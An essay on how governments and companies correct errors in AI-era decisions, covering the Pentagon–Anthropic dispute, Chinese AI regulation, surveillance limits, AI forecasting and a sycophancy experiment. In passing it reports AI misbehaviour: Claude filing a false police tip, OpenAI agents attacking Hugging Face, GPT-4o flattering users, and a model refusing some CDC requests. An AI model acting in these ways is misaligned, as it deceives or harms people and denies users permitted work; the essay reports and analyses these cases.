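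The requirement to inform directors may be the most useful part for correcting errors. It gives a board information that has not passed through each level of management, and it makes it harder for directors to say later that they did not know. But a quarter is a long time to wait when an error unfolds as quickly as the Hugging Face attack did. An anonymous report can also be difficult to investigate if only three people could have written it.

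The law's special protection is also narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it might leave out an engineer in another department who finds a problem. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A tester who thought GPT-4o was flattering its users, or an engineer who found a false tip on a police website, would probably have to rely on more general laws or the company's goodwill.

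## Who decides about AI in the United States and China

In the United States, courts, Congress and the next president can all reverse a government decision about AI, though often slowly. In China, the Communist Party's top leaders can quickly reverse almost any decision, but hardly anyone else can reverse a decision those leaders have made.

| Decision | Who decides in the US | Who can reverse it in the US | Who decides in China | Who can reverse it in China |
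|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military use of AI | The president and the defense secretary | The same officials; Congress, by law or by withholding money; courts, if it is illegal | The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs | In practice, Xi |
| Limits on developers | Congress, the president and the states | Courts, Congress or a later president | The Cyberspace Administration and several ministries | The same agencies, or party leaders above them |
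| Controls on chips and materials | The Commerce Department, under the president | The president, or Congress by law | Mainly the Ministry of Commerce | Party leaders |

### How Washington decides

A president can set much of the federal government's AI policy alone, including by undoing a predecessor's. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. States such as California have passed their own laws, and federal politicians are divided over whether to allow this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

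Chip controls are even easier to reverse. A 2018 law lets the president restrict exports for national security, the Commerce Department writes the rules, and most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency in court don't apply. In April 2025 the government required a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July it promised to grant the licenses. This quick reversal came during trade talks and after lobbying by Nvidia. Officials may have wanted something else more than they wanted the restriction, so the reversal isn't good evidence that they had learned the policy was failing.

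The US government tightened its chip controls again just before Trump met Xi in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Commerce Department could loosen them again without a vote in Congress.

The president commands the armed forces, and the defense secretary decides how they buy and use AI. A 2023 Pentagon directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons, but the department wrote the directive and can change it. Congress could pass a stricter law, but overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses. The department's 2026 dispute with Anthropic tested what the courts could do.

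### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The U.S. military had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details how this arrangement broke down. In fall 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the people who wrote existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

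On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

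Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, adding, "This decision is final." Some agencies complied within hours.

The Pentagon wrote its justification, a four-page memo dated March 2, one business day after the announcement. In it, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government later argued instead that the company might sabotage a future version. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, the memo's author emailed Anthropic about a new contract and said the two sides were "very close".

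Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In her final ruling on August 27, she found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

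The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government. On April 8 it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

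On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

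### What the courts corrected

Lin struck down the agencies' orders to stop using Claude, the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, and one of the two designations. She did not make the Pentagon buy anything, and she noted that it could choose any supplier. Anthropic got temporary relief after 27 days and a final judgment after six months. The other designation had not been overturned nine months after Hegseth signed it. The Pentagon had told its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, so without Lin's temporary order the staff could have finished before the appeals court ruled.

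The two courts applied different laws and drew different conclusions from Claude's unpredictability. At a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that it could justify treating Claude as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin pointed out that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind, so unpredictability doesn't explain why the government singled out Anthropic. Still, the appeals judges' worry was reasonable, because a model can refuse a task without anyone at the company intervening, as a commercial version of Claude did with some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

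The central dispute was mostly about aims and who may set them. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, argues that the officials most accountable to the public should define the terms of war, and that a supplier should not have a veto. No evidence about Claude could show that this view is wrong. If officials really believed that Anthropic could switch Claude off in the middle of a battle, they made a factual error. Punishing the company for its criticism was an abuse, and it may have achieved its purpose if it frightened other suppliers.

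Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. If Anthropic is right that it isn't, using it that way would fail to meet the Pentagon's own aims, and a supplier is well placed to notice such a problem first. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had "never raised" its concerns. Their models may have been better suited to the work, but a supplier that has since watched the government punish Anthropic has good reason to keep quiet about its own model's faults.

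### China's party commissions and algorithm registry

Xi leads the party bodies that make China's most important decisions about AI. The Central Military Commission runs the armed forces, and its rules give the final say to its chairman, Xi. By the end of January 2026, purges and investigations had left in place only Xi and one other of its seven original members. Xi also chairs a commission on cyberspace, whose office is also the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of public AI services. Since 2023 another party commission has overseen science and technology. Ministries write many of the detailed rules, but they answer to the party.

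China's legislature can legally annul government regulations, but it rarely opposes the leadership. In 2018 it voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the limit on presidential terms. Companies can sue an agency over how it treated them, but courts cannot strike down regulations or hear challenges to decisions about national defense. A Chinese company in Anthropic's position would have had almost no chance of winning a public ruling against the defense ministry.

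The Cyberspace Administration of China uses its algorithm registry to learn what companies offer to the public. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilize people have had to register them within ten working days of launch. They must describe how the algorithm works and assess its risks, and the agency publishes a summary. Similar requirements have applied to generative AI since August 2023, and the agency had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

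Officials can use a registry like this to find out which companies use a faulty kind of system. But the companies write their own descriptions, and the rules are largely about politically unacceptable content. The generative AI rules also exempt systems that an organization doesn't offer to the public, so they don't cover internal testing or military use. The registry would therefore be unlikely to reveal an error like the false police tip that Claude submitted during Anthropic's internal work.

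Chinese regulators sometimes correct their own mistakes. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration proposed making developers guarantee that their training data was accurate, which is impossible for a model trained on much of the internet. After companies and scholars objected, the final rules in July required only that developers take effective measures to improve the data. The agency could change the rules easily because they were still a draft, and probably also because no top leader had publicly committed to them. Party leaders can also reverse larger decisions quickly. In October 2025 China announced broad export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers need, and suspended them a month later after Xi met Trump.

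Outsiders know little about how advice about AI, or from AI models, reaches China's top leaders. In April 2025 a professor lectured the party's Politburo at a study session on AI. Chinese military journals and procurement notices show interest in AI that helps commanders assess a situation and compare plans. But there is no good public evidence on whether Xi reads assessments written by AI, who chooses the models, or whether an analysis he would dislike could reach him. Jost's work on Chinese security institutions suggests that a leader's access to unwelcome analysis may change during his time in power.

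The public knows little about how AI advice reaches the American president either. But Anthropic's lawsuit made the Pentagon's memos and emails public, so outsiders could see how little support the designation had. The absence of such disputes in China is therefore weak evidence that its leaders make fewer mistakes.

### What Trump and Xi said about human control

Xi called for keeping AI under human control when he visited the White House in September 2026, while Trump resisted new limits on the technology, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. They differed again in Shenzhen on November 19, when Trump opposed worldwide rules and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation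 as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The most specific commitment came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described the agreement between Trump and Xi to CNBC on November 20, after returning from the talks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, or superintelligence, is the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. Bessent added that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

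Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The details reported so far come from Bessent's interview. They leave unclear whether the rule covers every military decision, which would be much stricter, or only major actions, and whether a person who approves a hundred targets an hour counts as "involved."

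Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. A written promise lets critics compare a government's actions with what it promised, although the government may still break it. If an AI system chose and struck a target without a human decision, either government could now say that the strike was not major or that the other side had misunderstood the agreement.

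### Six government AI systems

Human control can also fail when it is written into a system's rules. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems in as many countries:

- license plate readers in the United States
- facial recognition vans in Britain
- SlimmeCheck, which screened welfare applications in Amsterdam
- Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify people as possible targets
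- China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system in Xinjiang
- Sfera, a facial recognition system in Moscow

The researchers used public documents and press investigations to follow each system from the original idea through testing, launch and oversight. They had expected large differences between democracies and autocracies, but found many of the same weaknesses in both. For example, users failed to follow the procedures meant to give humans control.

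Centralized systems under executive authorities, especially in the military and security services, often escaped formal oversight. The problem with fragmented systems was that they spread responsibility among many organizations. For example, if a camera misreads a license plate and police stop the wrong driver, the manufacturer can blame the officer for not checking, and the police can blame the manufacturer. Splitting up control therefore helps to correct errors only if someone is clearly accountable for each part.

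Six cases can't show how common these problems are. The researchers chose systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control that had enough public documentation in English, so the most secret ones are missing. A government can also catch an error early. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck in a pilot, found that it was still biased, and abandoned it.

### One Western AI project

Some people want to merge the leading Western AI efforts into one project, probably under the US government. The research organization Forethought examined the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

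Merging Western companies' AI efforts into a single project would largely end the race between them, although teams inside the project might still compete. The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling computing power might give the United States a larger lead, and so more time to slow down at a dangerous stage. But China could respond by merging its own efforts, and it would be politically hard to pause a project whose purpose was to beat China. The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would be a more valuable target.

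Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power, because the merged project would have no Western rival, other people would have less access to advanced AI, and the project's leaders would work very closely with the government. Mainly for this reason, its best guess is that a merger would be harmful overall, though it stresses that this is very uncertain.

Owen Cotton-Barratt compares a single dominant project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over everyone else and corrupts people who mean to use it well. Even if the project's leaders were kind, everyone else would depend on their goodwill. Most people behave decently partly because they need others' cooperation, and leaders with overwhelming power would not need it. The project would also attract people who want power. The argument is mostly about abuse and legitimacy, but it also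 applies to error, because leaders who don't need anyone's cooperation have less reason to listen to criticism. Cotton-Barratt deliberately presents only one side and accepts that a single project might still be the best option.

The main reply is that every additional project is another chance for a disaster. If each of five independent projects had a 5 percent chance of building a catastrophically dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 23 percent (1 − 0.95^5), compared with 5 percent for a single project. But companies that copy each other's methods are not independent, and if their risks largely overlap, the total could be much closer to 5 percent. A single project would also build many models, each of which could be dangerous. Finally, the comparison assumes that merging the projects would leave the risk per project at 5 percent, but a careless political appointee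 in charge of the only project could make it much higher.

If there were only one project, people could no longer compare it with domestic rivals. If a company says a safety test would delay a model by a year, and a competitor runs the test in a month, everyone can see that the company was wrong. The managers of a single project could compare it only with its own past or with China's efforts, which they would know much less about.

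Outside criticism would also weaken, because fewer people would have both the expertise to find faults and a reason to expose them. In Anthropic's case, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting the company. After a merger, many of these people would probably work for the project, and secrecy rules might stop them from describing what they knew. If they resigned, they would have no comparable Western employer to join.

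A single project could reverse some decisions faster, for example by stopping a dangerous training run with one order. But if its leaders refused to give that order, the government could not turn to another supplier the way it could when it fell out with Anthropic. Forethought also notes that a single project would keep its checks and balances only as a matter of policy, so its leaders could abandon them more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

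One compromise would be for a single project to train the underlying models and let many companies adapt and sell them. Customers could compare the companies' products, but any flaw in the underlying model could appear in all of them. Merging several projects into one would also probably be hard to reverse. A government with several projects can still combine them later, but it would have to overcome the people running a single project to split it up, and they might be very powerful by then.

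## Whether AI lets leaders see past their subordinates

The leaders of a single AI project would have few outside critics and would depend heavily on reports from their own staff. Leaders need such reports partly because nobody can go through every invoice, photograph and complaint that a large organization produces. AI models can go through much more of it than any staff could. If leaders can get the raw data and have AI interpret it, they may no longer need the summaries that subordinates distort. For example, a government that estimates its harvest from satellite images doesn't need grain figures from village, district and provincial officials.

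Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, writes that China's leaders want to see events on the ground without relying on reports from officials, who have careers to protect. He puts the number of surveillance cameras in the country at 700 million, while Truex, in his interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, puts it at 400 million. The authorities have begun to combine data across the provinces around Beijing and around Shanghai, where about a fifth of the population lives, but information from Tibet still passes through layers of officials.

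### Hayek's argument and how AI weakens it

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner could never run an economy efficiently, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A carrier knows which vehicles are about to travel half-empty, and a shopkeeper knows what a regular customer will want next week. Much of this knowledge would be out of date by the time a planner received it, people can't put all of it into words, and no single mind could take it all in. Hayek concluded that the people who have the knowledge should make the decisions. His argument would apply even if every subordinate were honest.

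In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI makes knowledge easier to transmit and process. It can turn practical know-how into data, for instance by learning from transcripts of skilled people at work, and it can analyze far more data in one place than a human planner could. Walmart's headquarters may now be better than a local shopkeeper at predicting what a customer will buy.

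Their model has a headquarters and N local managers, each with a shop. When headquarters coordinates the shops, a manager's effort becomes λ times as productive, but headquarters can handle only K shops. A manager working alone achieves a fraction α of what the same effort would produce together with headquarters. If the shops are alike, central ownership is sure to be better when

λ > (N / K) × [1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1)]

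Suppose there are 100 shops and α is one half. To meet this condition, coordination has to make effort about 7.6 times as productive if headquarters can handle only 20 shops, but only about 1.5 times as productive if AI lets headquarters handle all 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger companies, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find early signs of this in American retailing. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used software to tell each shop what to bake, when to bake it and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was to carry out the plan, "not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. The four largest retailers' share of the market has grown from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent today. But most of these changes happened before modern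 AI, and mergers or weak competition policy could also explain some of them. These examples also don't show whether companies made fewer mistakes after they centralized.

No manager in the model falsifies anything, so any knowledge that can be transmitted reaches headquarters intact. That is reasonable for cash register data, which record sales whether or not the manager fears headquarters, but less reasonable for the manager's explanation of why sales fell. The model also implies that managers who don't own their shops have less reason to study the neighborhood's tastes. They could therefore stop collecting local knowledge, even though headquarters would have excellent access to it.

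### Data from frightened people

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari suggested that AI could turn the main handicap of twentieth-century dictatorships, their desire to concentrate all information in one place, into a decisive advantage. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argued the opposite. Officials manipulate the numbers their careers depend on, and citizens who fear the government hide what they think, so AI trained on this data learns the falsehoods too.

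AI can then make the ruler's own beliefs look independently confirmed. Suppose that two districts are equally discontented, but the ruler distrusts the northern one and sends twice as many police there. They record twice as many offenses. A model trained on these records rates the north as twice as dangerous and recommends keeping the extra police, who go on recording more offenses. The same thing can happen in a democracy, but courts, journalists and opposition parties are more likely to expose it there. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) describes the claims in the earlier article as plausible rather than proven, and points to research by the political scientist Eddie Yang as a proper test.

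Yang studied censorship using 10 million posts from the Chinese social media platform Weibo, which he scored with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. In the latest version of the study, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, he reports that AI censors less accurately the more repression there has been, especially during political crises. This is probably because people who fear punishment avoid sensitive subjects, so AI has few examples to learn from. In a crisis, people suddenly write what they had been keeping to themselves, and the AI doesn't recognize it.

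Adding more censored data barely helped, because even ten times as many posts from people who avoid a subject contain little about it. Accuracy improved significantly when Yang added posts from Twitter, where Chinese-speaking users discussed similar subjects without censorship. An authoritarian government may therefore depend on free speech abroad to control speech at home. Law (2026) argues in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that this remedy is only partial, because people inside China use coded expressions that may not appear on foreign platforms.

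Newer models probably weaken Yang's result. Older censorship systems needed many labeled posts for training, whereas officials can tell a modern language model what to look for. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked dataset of 133,000 items, with instructions for sorting content into 38 categories. Many language models are also trained on text from around the world, so their training data already includes some of the information that Yang had to add from Twitter. But Chinese-language text favors the government. The state-approved encyclopedia Baidu Baike has more than 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia, as Yang (2024) notes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*.

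Language models still had trouble with coded language recently. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025) describes how Chinese users replace offensive words with similar-sounding ones, and cites research showing that models struggle with this. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested several models on disguised language in online reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most disguised reviews but also raised more false alarms. Most of the models tested were small or inexpensive, and today's best ones would probably do better.

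However, Yang measured how well AI recognizes sensitive posts, not how well a ruler understands the public. Even a model that recognized every sensitive post would miss the opinions people decide not to write down, so a government using it might still not know how many people would welcome the end of a policy.

Fear doesn't silence everyone, though. Qin, Stromberg and Wu analyzed 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 in *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*. They found millions that discussed protests and strikes, and report that posts were highly informative in predicting such events and corruption charges. The evidence on corruption is mixed. An article in ProMarket compared 200 high-ranking officials who faced corruption charges with 480 similar officials who didn't. Posts helped predict who would be charged a year later, but given one official from each group, the prediction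 would identify the charged one less than 60 percent of the time. Only a third of the charged officials had ever appeared in a post about corruption. People seem to write more freely about a strike everyone in town can see than about a powerful official's finances.

### The calibration dilemma

A government that uses AI to find dangerous people has to decide how suspicious someone must look before the system flags them. Lowering this threshold means missing fewer real opponents but flagging more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the "calibration dilemma", which is especially severe because serious opponents are rare.

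Suppose that 100 people in a city of one million are real threats, and a test classifies 99 percent of both threats and innocent people correctly. It finds 99 of the threats but also flags 1 percent of the other 999,900 people, or 9,999, so only about one flagged person in a hundred is a threat. The table compares this test with two stricter settings, whose error rates are invented.

| Setting | Threats found | Threats missed | Innocent people flagged |
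|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 99% of threats, flags 1% of innocent people | 99 | 1 | 9,999 |
| Finds 90%, flags 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Finds 50%, flags 0.01% | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, and that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". They may be right about a perfect one, but a much better one is possible. If the police retested everyone flagged by the first test, using an equally accurate test with independent errors, about 98 threats and 100 innocent people would remain. About half of the suspects would then be real threats, instead of one in a hundred.

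The greater difficulty is getting a second test whose errors are independent, since both would probably be trained on the same police files. The government also has no good way to measure accuracy. If the police detain someone before a protest, they never find out whether that person would have organized it, so a government that acts on every warning destroys much of the evidence about which warnings were false. Opponents also change their behavior when they learn what the system looks for, so a test that was accurate last year may not be accurate now.

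Some governments may not mind the false alarms. In Truex's interview, the political scientist Jennifer Pan says Chinese officials accept many false alarms to avoid missing a real threat. Judged by these officials' aims, detaining innocent people is an error only if it wastes too many resources or provokes a backlash. Her colleague Molly Roberts adds that more accurate AI might cause less backlash and so strengthen surveillance.

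Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for narrower tasks, such as recognizing someone the police are already looking for. *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, from MIT Economics, describes research which found that Chinese authorities bought facial recognition technology after protests, and that it then reduced later ones. Fewer protests help a government stay in power but can hurt its ability to correct errors, because protests are also a way for it to learn that a policy is failing. Facial recognition can therefore leave a government less informed even when it identifies people accurately.

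### Health codes and the end of zero-covid

During the pandemic, China gave people a health code on their phones, usually green, yellow or red. The color could determine whether someone was allowed to travel, enter a public building or even leave home. Some people had to quarantine because of errors in their phones' location data, often without a clear explanation or a practical way to appeal.

In 2022 customers of several rural banks in Henan province couldn't withdraw their savings, and some tried to travel there to protest. Local officials reportedly stopped them by turning their Covid health codes red. Anyone in Beijing who relied on the codes would have mistaken angry depositors for health risks. A system meant to give the government better information about its citizens also gave local officials a new way to hide a problem.

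In October 2022 a protester hung banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge that called for an end to lockdowns and for Xi's removal. On November 24 a fire in a high-rise in Ürümqi killed ten people, and many blamed the lockdown for trapping the victims. Protests followed in several cities, with the largest in Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometers away. People held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. On December 7 the government announced its broadest relaxation of covid rules since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters, which would make people more reluctant to signal their discontent this way again.

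Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control until people revolt and then abruptly loosens it. The case is weaker evidence about AI than they suggest. The color codes mostly enforced officials' rules rather than predicting who would rebel. The economy was also suffering, and officials were describing the latest variant as milder. It isn't clear whether China's leaders didn't know how angry people were, despite the surveillance, or knew and thought they could ignore it.

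A later episode in Henan shows more directly that cameras can record what people have done but miss what they are planning to do. In 2024 students in Zhengzhou began cycling 65 kilometers through the night to eat breakfast in Kaifeng. According to Weber, the authorities monitored these trips for weeks with cameras, drones and AI, but were still shocked when tens of thousands joined.

### Which data fear can spoil

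Frightened citizens can avoid criticizing the government, but they can't hide a failed harvest from satellite images. The argument about falsified data is therefore strong for speech, surveys and officials' own figures, but much weaker for physical measurements, such as the night-time lights in Martinez's study.

Local officials in China used to report air pollution levels themselves, until the central government installed monitors that sent it readings automatically. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Greenstone, He and colleagues found that reported levels of one common pollutant immediately rose by 35 percent. The air had not suddenly become worse, so the earlier reports had been too low. This is probably the best evidence that a government can learn the truth by going around its officials. But the government didn't need AI to do this, and officials soon found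 ways to interfere. In 2016, some in the city of Xi'an stuffed cotton into the monitors to make the air look cleaner.

A source's reliability depends on how hard it is to falsify and who controls it. During the Great Leap Forward, officials could impress visitors by moving rice plants from several fields into one beside the road, but they couldn't have done that for a whole province. Bank records are usually reliable because each payment leaves a trace with both the sender and the recipient, but they are less reliable when the bank is corrupt. The police said a criminal group had used fictitious loans to take money out of the Henan banks, so the loans would have looked ordinary to an AI model that read only those banks' books.

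Physical data also leave out much of what a leader needs to know. Satellite images might have shown Mao that the 1959 harvest was small, but not that the villagers had no hidden grain, which mattered just as much. The images might not have persuaded him either. AI can help a leader who wants to know the truth, but some leaders benefit from being able to say they didn't know. Weber notes that Beijing has long tolerated complaints about local officials because they direct anger away from the top. If citizens believe that the central government sees everything, they may blame it for every problem, including local ones.

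AI also shortens the chain of reports without removing it. Subordinates still decide where to put the sensors, what counts as a problem and what appears on the leader's screen, and the companies that sell the systems have reason to exaggerate their reliability. A single office that controls the leader's information could mislead the leader more easily than five levels of officials who don't coordinate their lies. And a leader who learns the truth still needs people to act on it. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) makes a similar point about repression, noting that a regime's agents can shirk or disobey however much the regime sees.

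### A company that reads its employees' messages and code

A company can give an AI model access to nearly everything its employees write at work. Leaders can have code checked without relying much on what its author says about it, because running a program shows whether it crashes. An engineer can still write code that passes the company's tests without doing what it is meant to do, but another engineer or an AI model can discover this by running it.

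Frontier AI companies could benefit most from reading the logs of their own AI systems. An AI model that read every log might have noticed Claude's false police tip within hours, or connected the warning signs before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, without any employee having to bring bad news to a superior. The logs would have to be kept out of the agents' reach, and someone would have to take the warning seriously.

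Employees' messages are more like posts on Weibo. If the Netflix managers who kept quiet about Qwikster had told each other their doubts in writing, Reed Hastings could have learned of them through a model that read the company's messages. That would probably work well only the first time. Afterwards, careful managers would discuss their doubts in person or on their own phones, and ambitious ones might praise the chief executive's plans in messages they expected the model to read. The chief executive would then see growing support for a plan that few people believed in. The distortion should be smaller than in a dictatorship, because employees risk their jobs and not prison. It would be worst where people have the most to lose, such as at a company where they hold valuable shares they can't yet sell.

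When few employees know about a problem, even an accurate model will flag mostly people who don't. Suppose 10 of a company's 20,000 employees know about a serious hidden problem, and a model that reads everyone's messages is 99 percent accurate. It will probably flag all 10, along with about 200 people who know nothing. Finding the problem is worth 200 false alarms if a flag only means that an auditor reads a few more documents. But if flagged employees face a hostile interview, the company will frighten 200 innocent people, and everyone else will learn to put less in writing.

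A company could protect its source of information by having the model report only aggregate figures, such as the share of engineers who doubt that a product is ready. This would work only if employees believed that the chief executive couldn't get their names. A board or an outside auditor could make that promise credible by controlling access to the messages, but only if the chief executive can't replace the board or dismiss the auditor. So leaders whom nobody can overrule, and who therefore most need this information, would find it hardest to get.

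## How AI advice changes decisions

A leader who can't get honest opinions from employees could ask an AI adviser, which is an AI model that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. A product manager who expects a launch to fail may hurt her career by saying so, but a model has no job or promotion to lose if it puts the chance of failure at 70 percent. Some people hope that AI advisers will solve the "Galileo problem", in which a society suppresses a truth because it is unpopular. Developers can train a model to predict events and then publish its track record, which would give a leader some reason to take its forecasts seriously even when they are unwelcome.

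AI forecasts are now very good, but it is much less clear what people do after hearing them, or after a few minutes of friendly conversation with a chatbot.

### How AI forecasts compare with skilled humans

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The AI systems can't see the professionals' answers. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of the best AI systems by 20 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, that means giving about 22 percent more probability to what actually happened. By spring 2026, the professionals' lead had fallen to 1.25 points. In the latest results, reported on December 1 (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), it was 0.26 points, or about 0.3 percent more probability, which is far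 too little to distinguish from luck.

Four of the ten professionals outscored every individual AI system. Combining more AI systems doesn't necessarily help. A team of the ten best systems nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 trailed them by 12 points. The weaker systems probably added errors that didn't cancel out, which is likely if many of them relied on similar models and the same news.

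The Forecasting Research Institute also reports, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events, on this continuously updated test. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but it fairly objects in *Not So Fast* that these superforecasters worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams.

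A leader should probably worry more about forecasters copying market prices, since a decision about a secret project has no market price. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the market's current price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it.

Leaders also tend to need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a serious accident is if the company releases a model in June. As Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought AI had improved since but still trailed the top superforecasters.

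Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a company usually delays products that have serious problems. Delayed products will then fail more often than others, so a forecaster could correctly say that a product is more likely to fail if the company delays it, even if the delay itself does no harm. A leader deciding whether to delay a product wants to know what the delay would cause. Researchers are testing AI on such causal questions with a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

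A further problem for the leaders of AI companies is that AI advice seems least reliable on the subject they most need to understand, the speed of AI progress. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. It did so within months. One such error could be bad luck, but a series of errors in the same direction suggests a bias.

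### Thirty decisions and a flattering chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how talking to a sycophantic AI beforehand affects people's decisions. They gave about 1,500 American adults ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that economists often study. Participants divided money between savings and shares, estimated a tax bill, or chose how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Most of the decisions affected what they earned.

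Participants said which way they were leaning. Some then decided immediately, while others first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.2 or on GPT-4o, whose flattering update OpenAI had withdrawn the year before. One participant was inclined to sign up for a lot of paid counting tasks. The chatbot replied that this could raise their earnings, but that repetitive work can feel longer than people expect.

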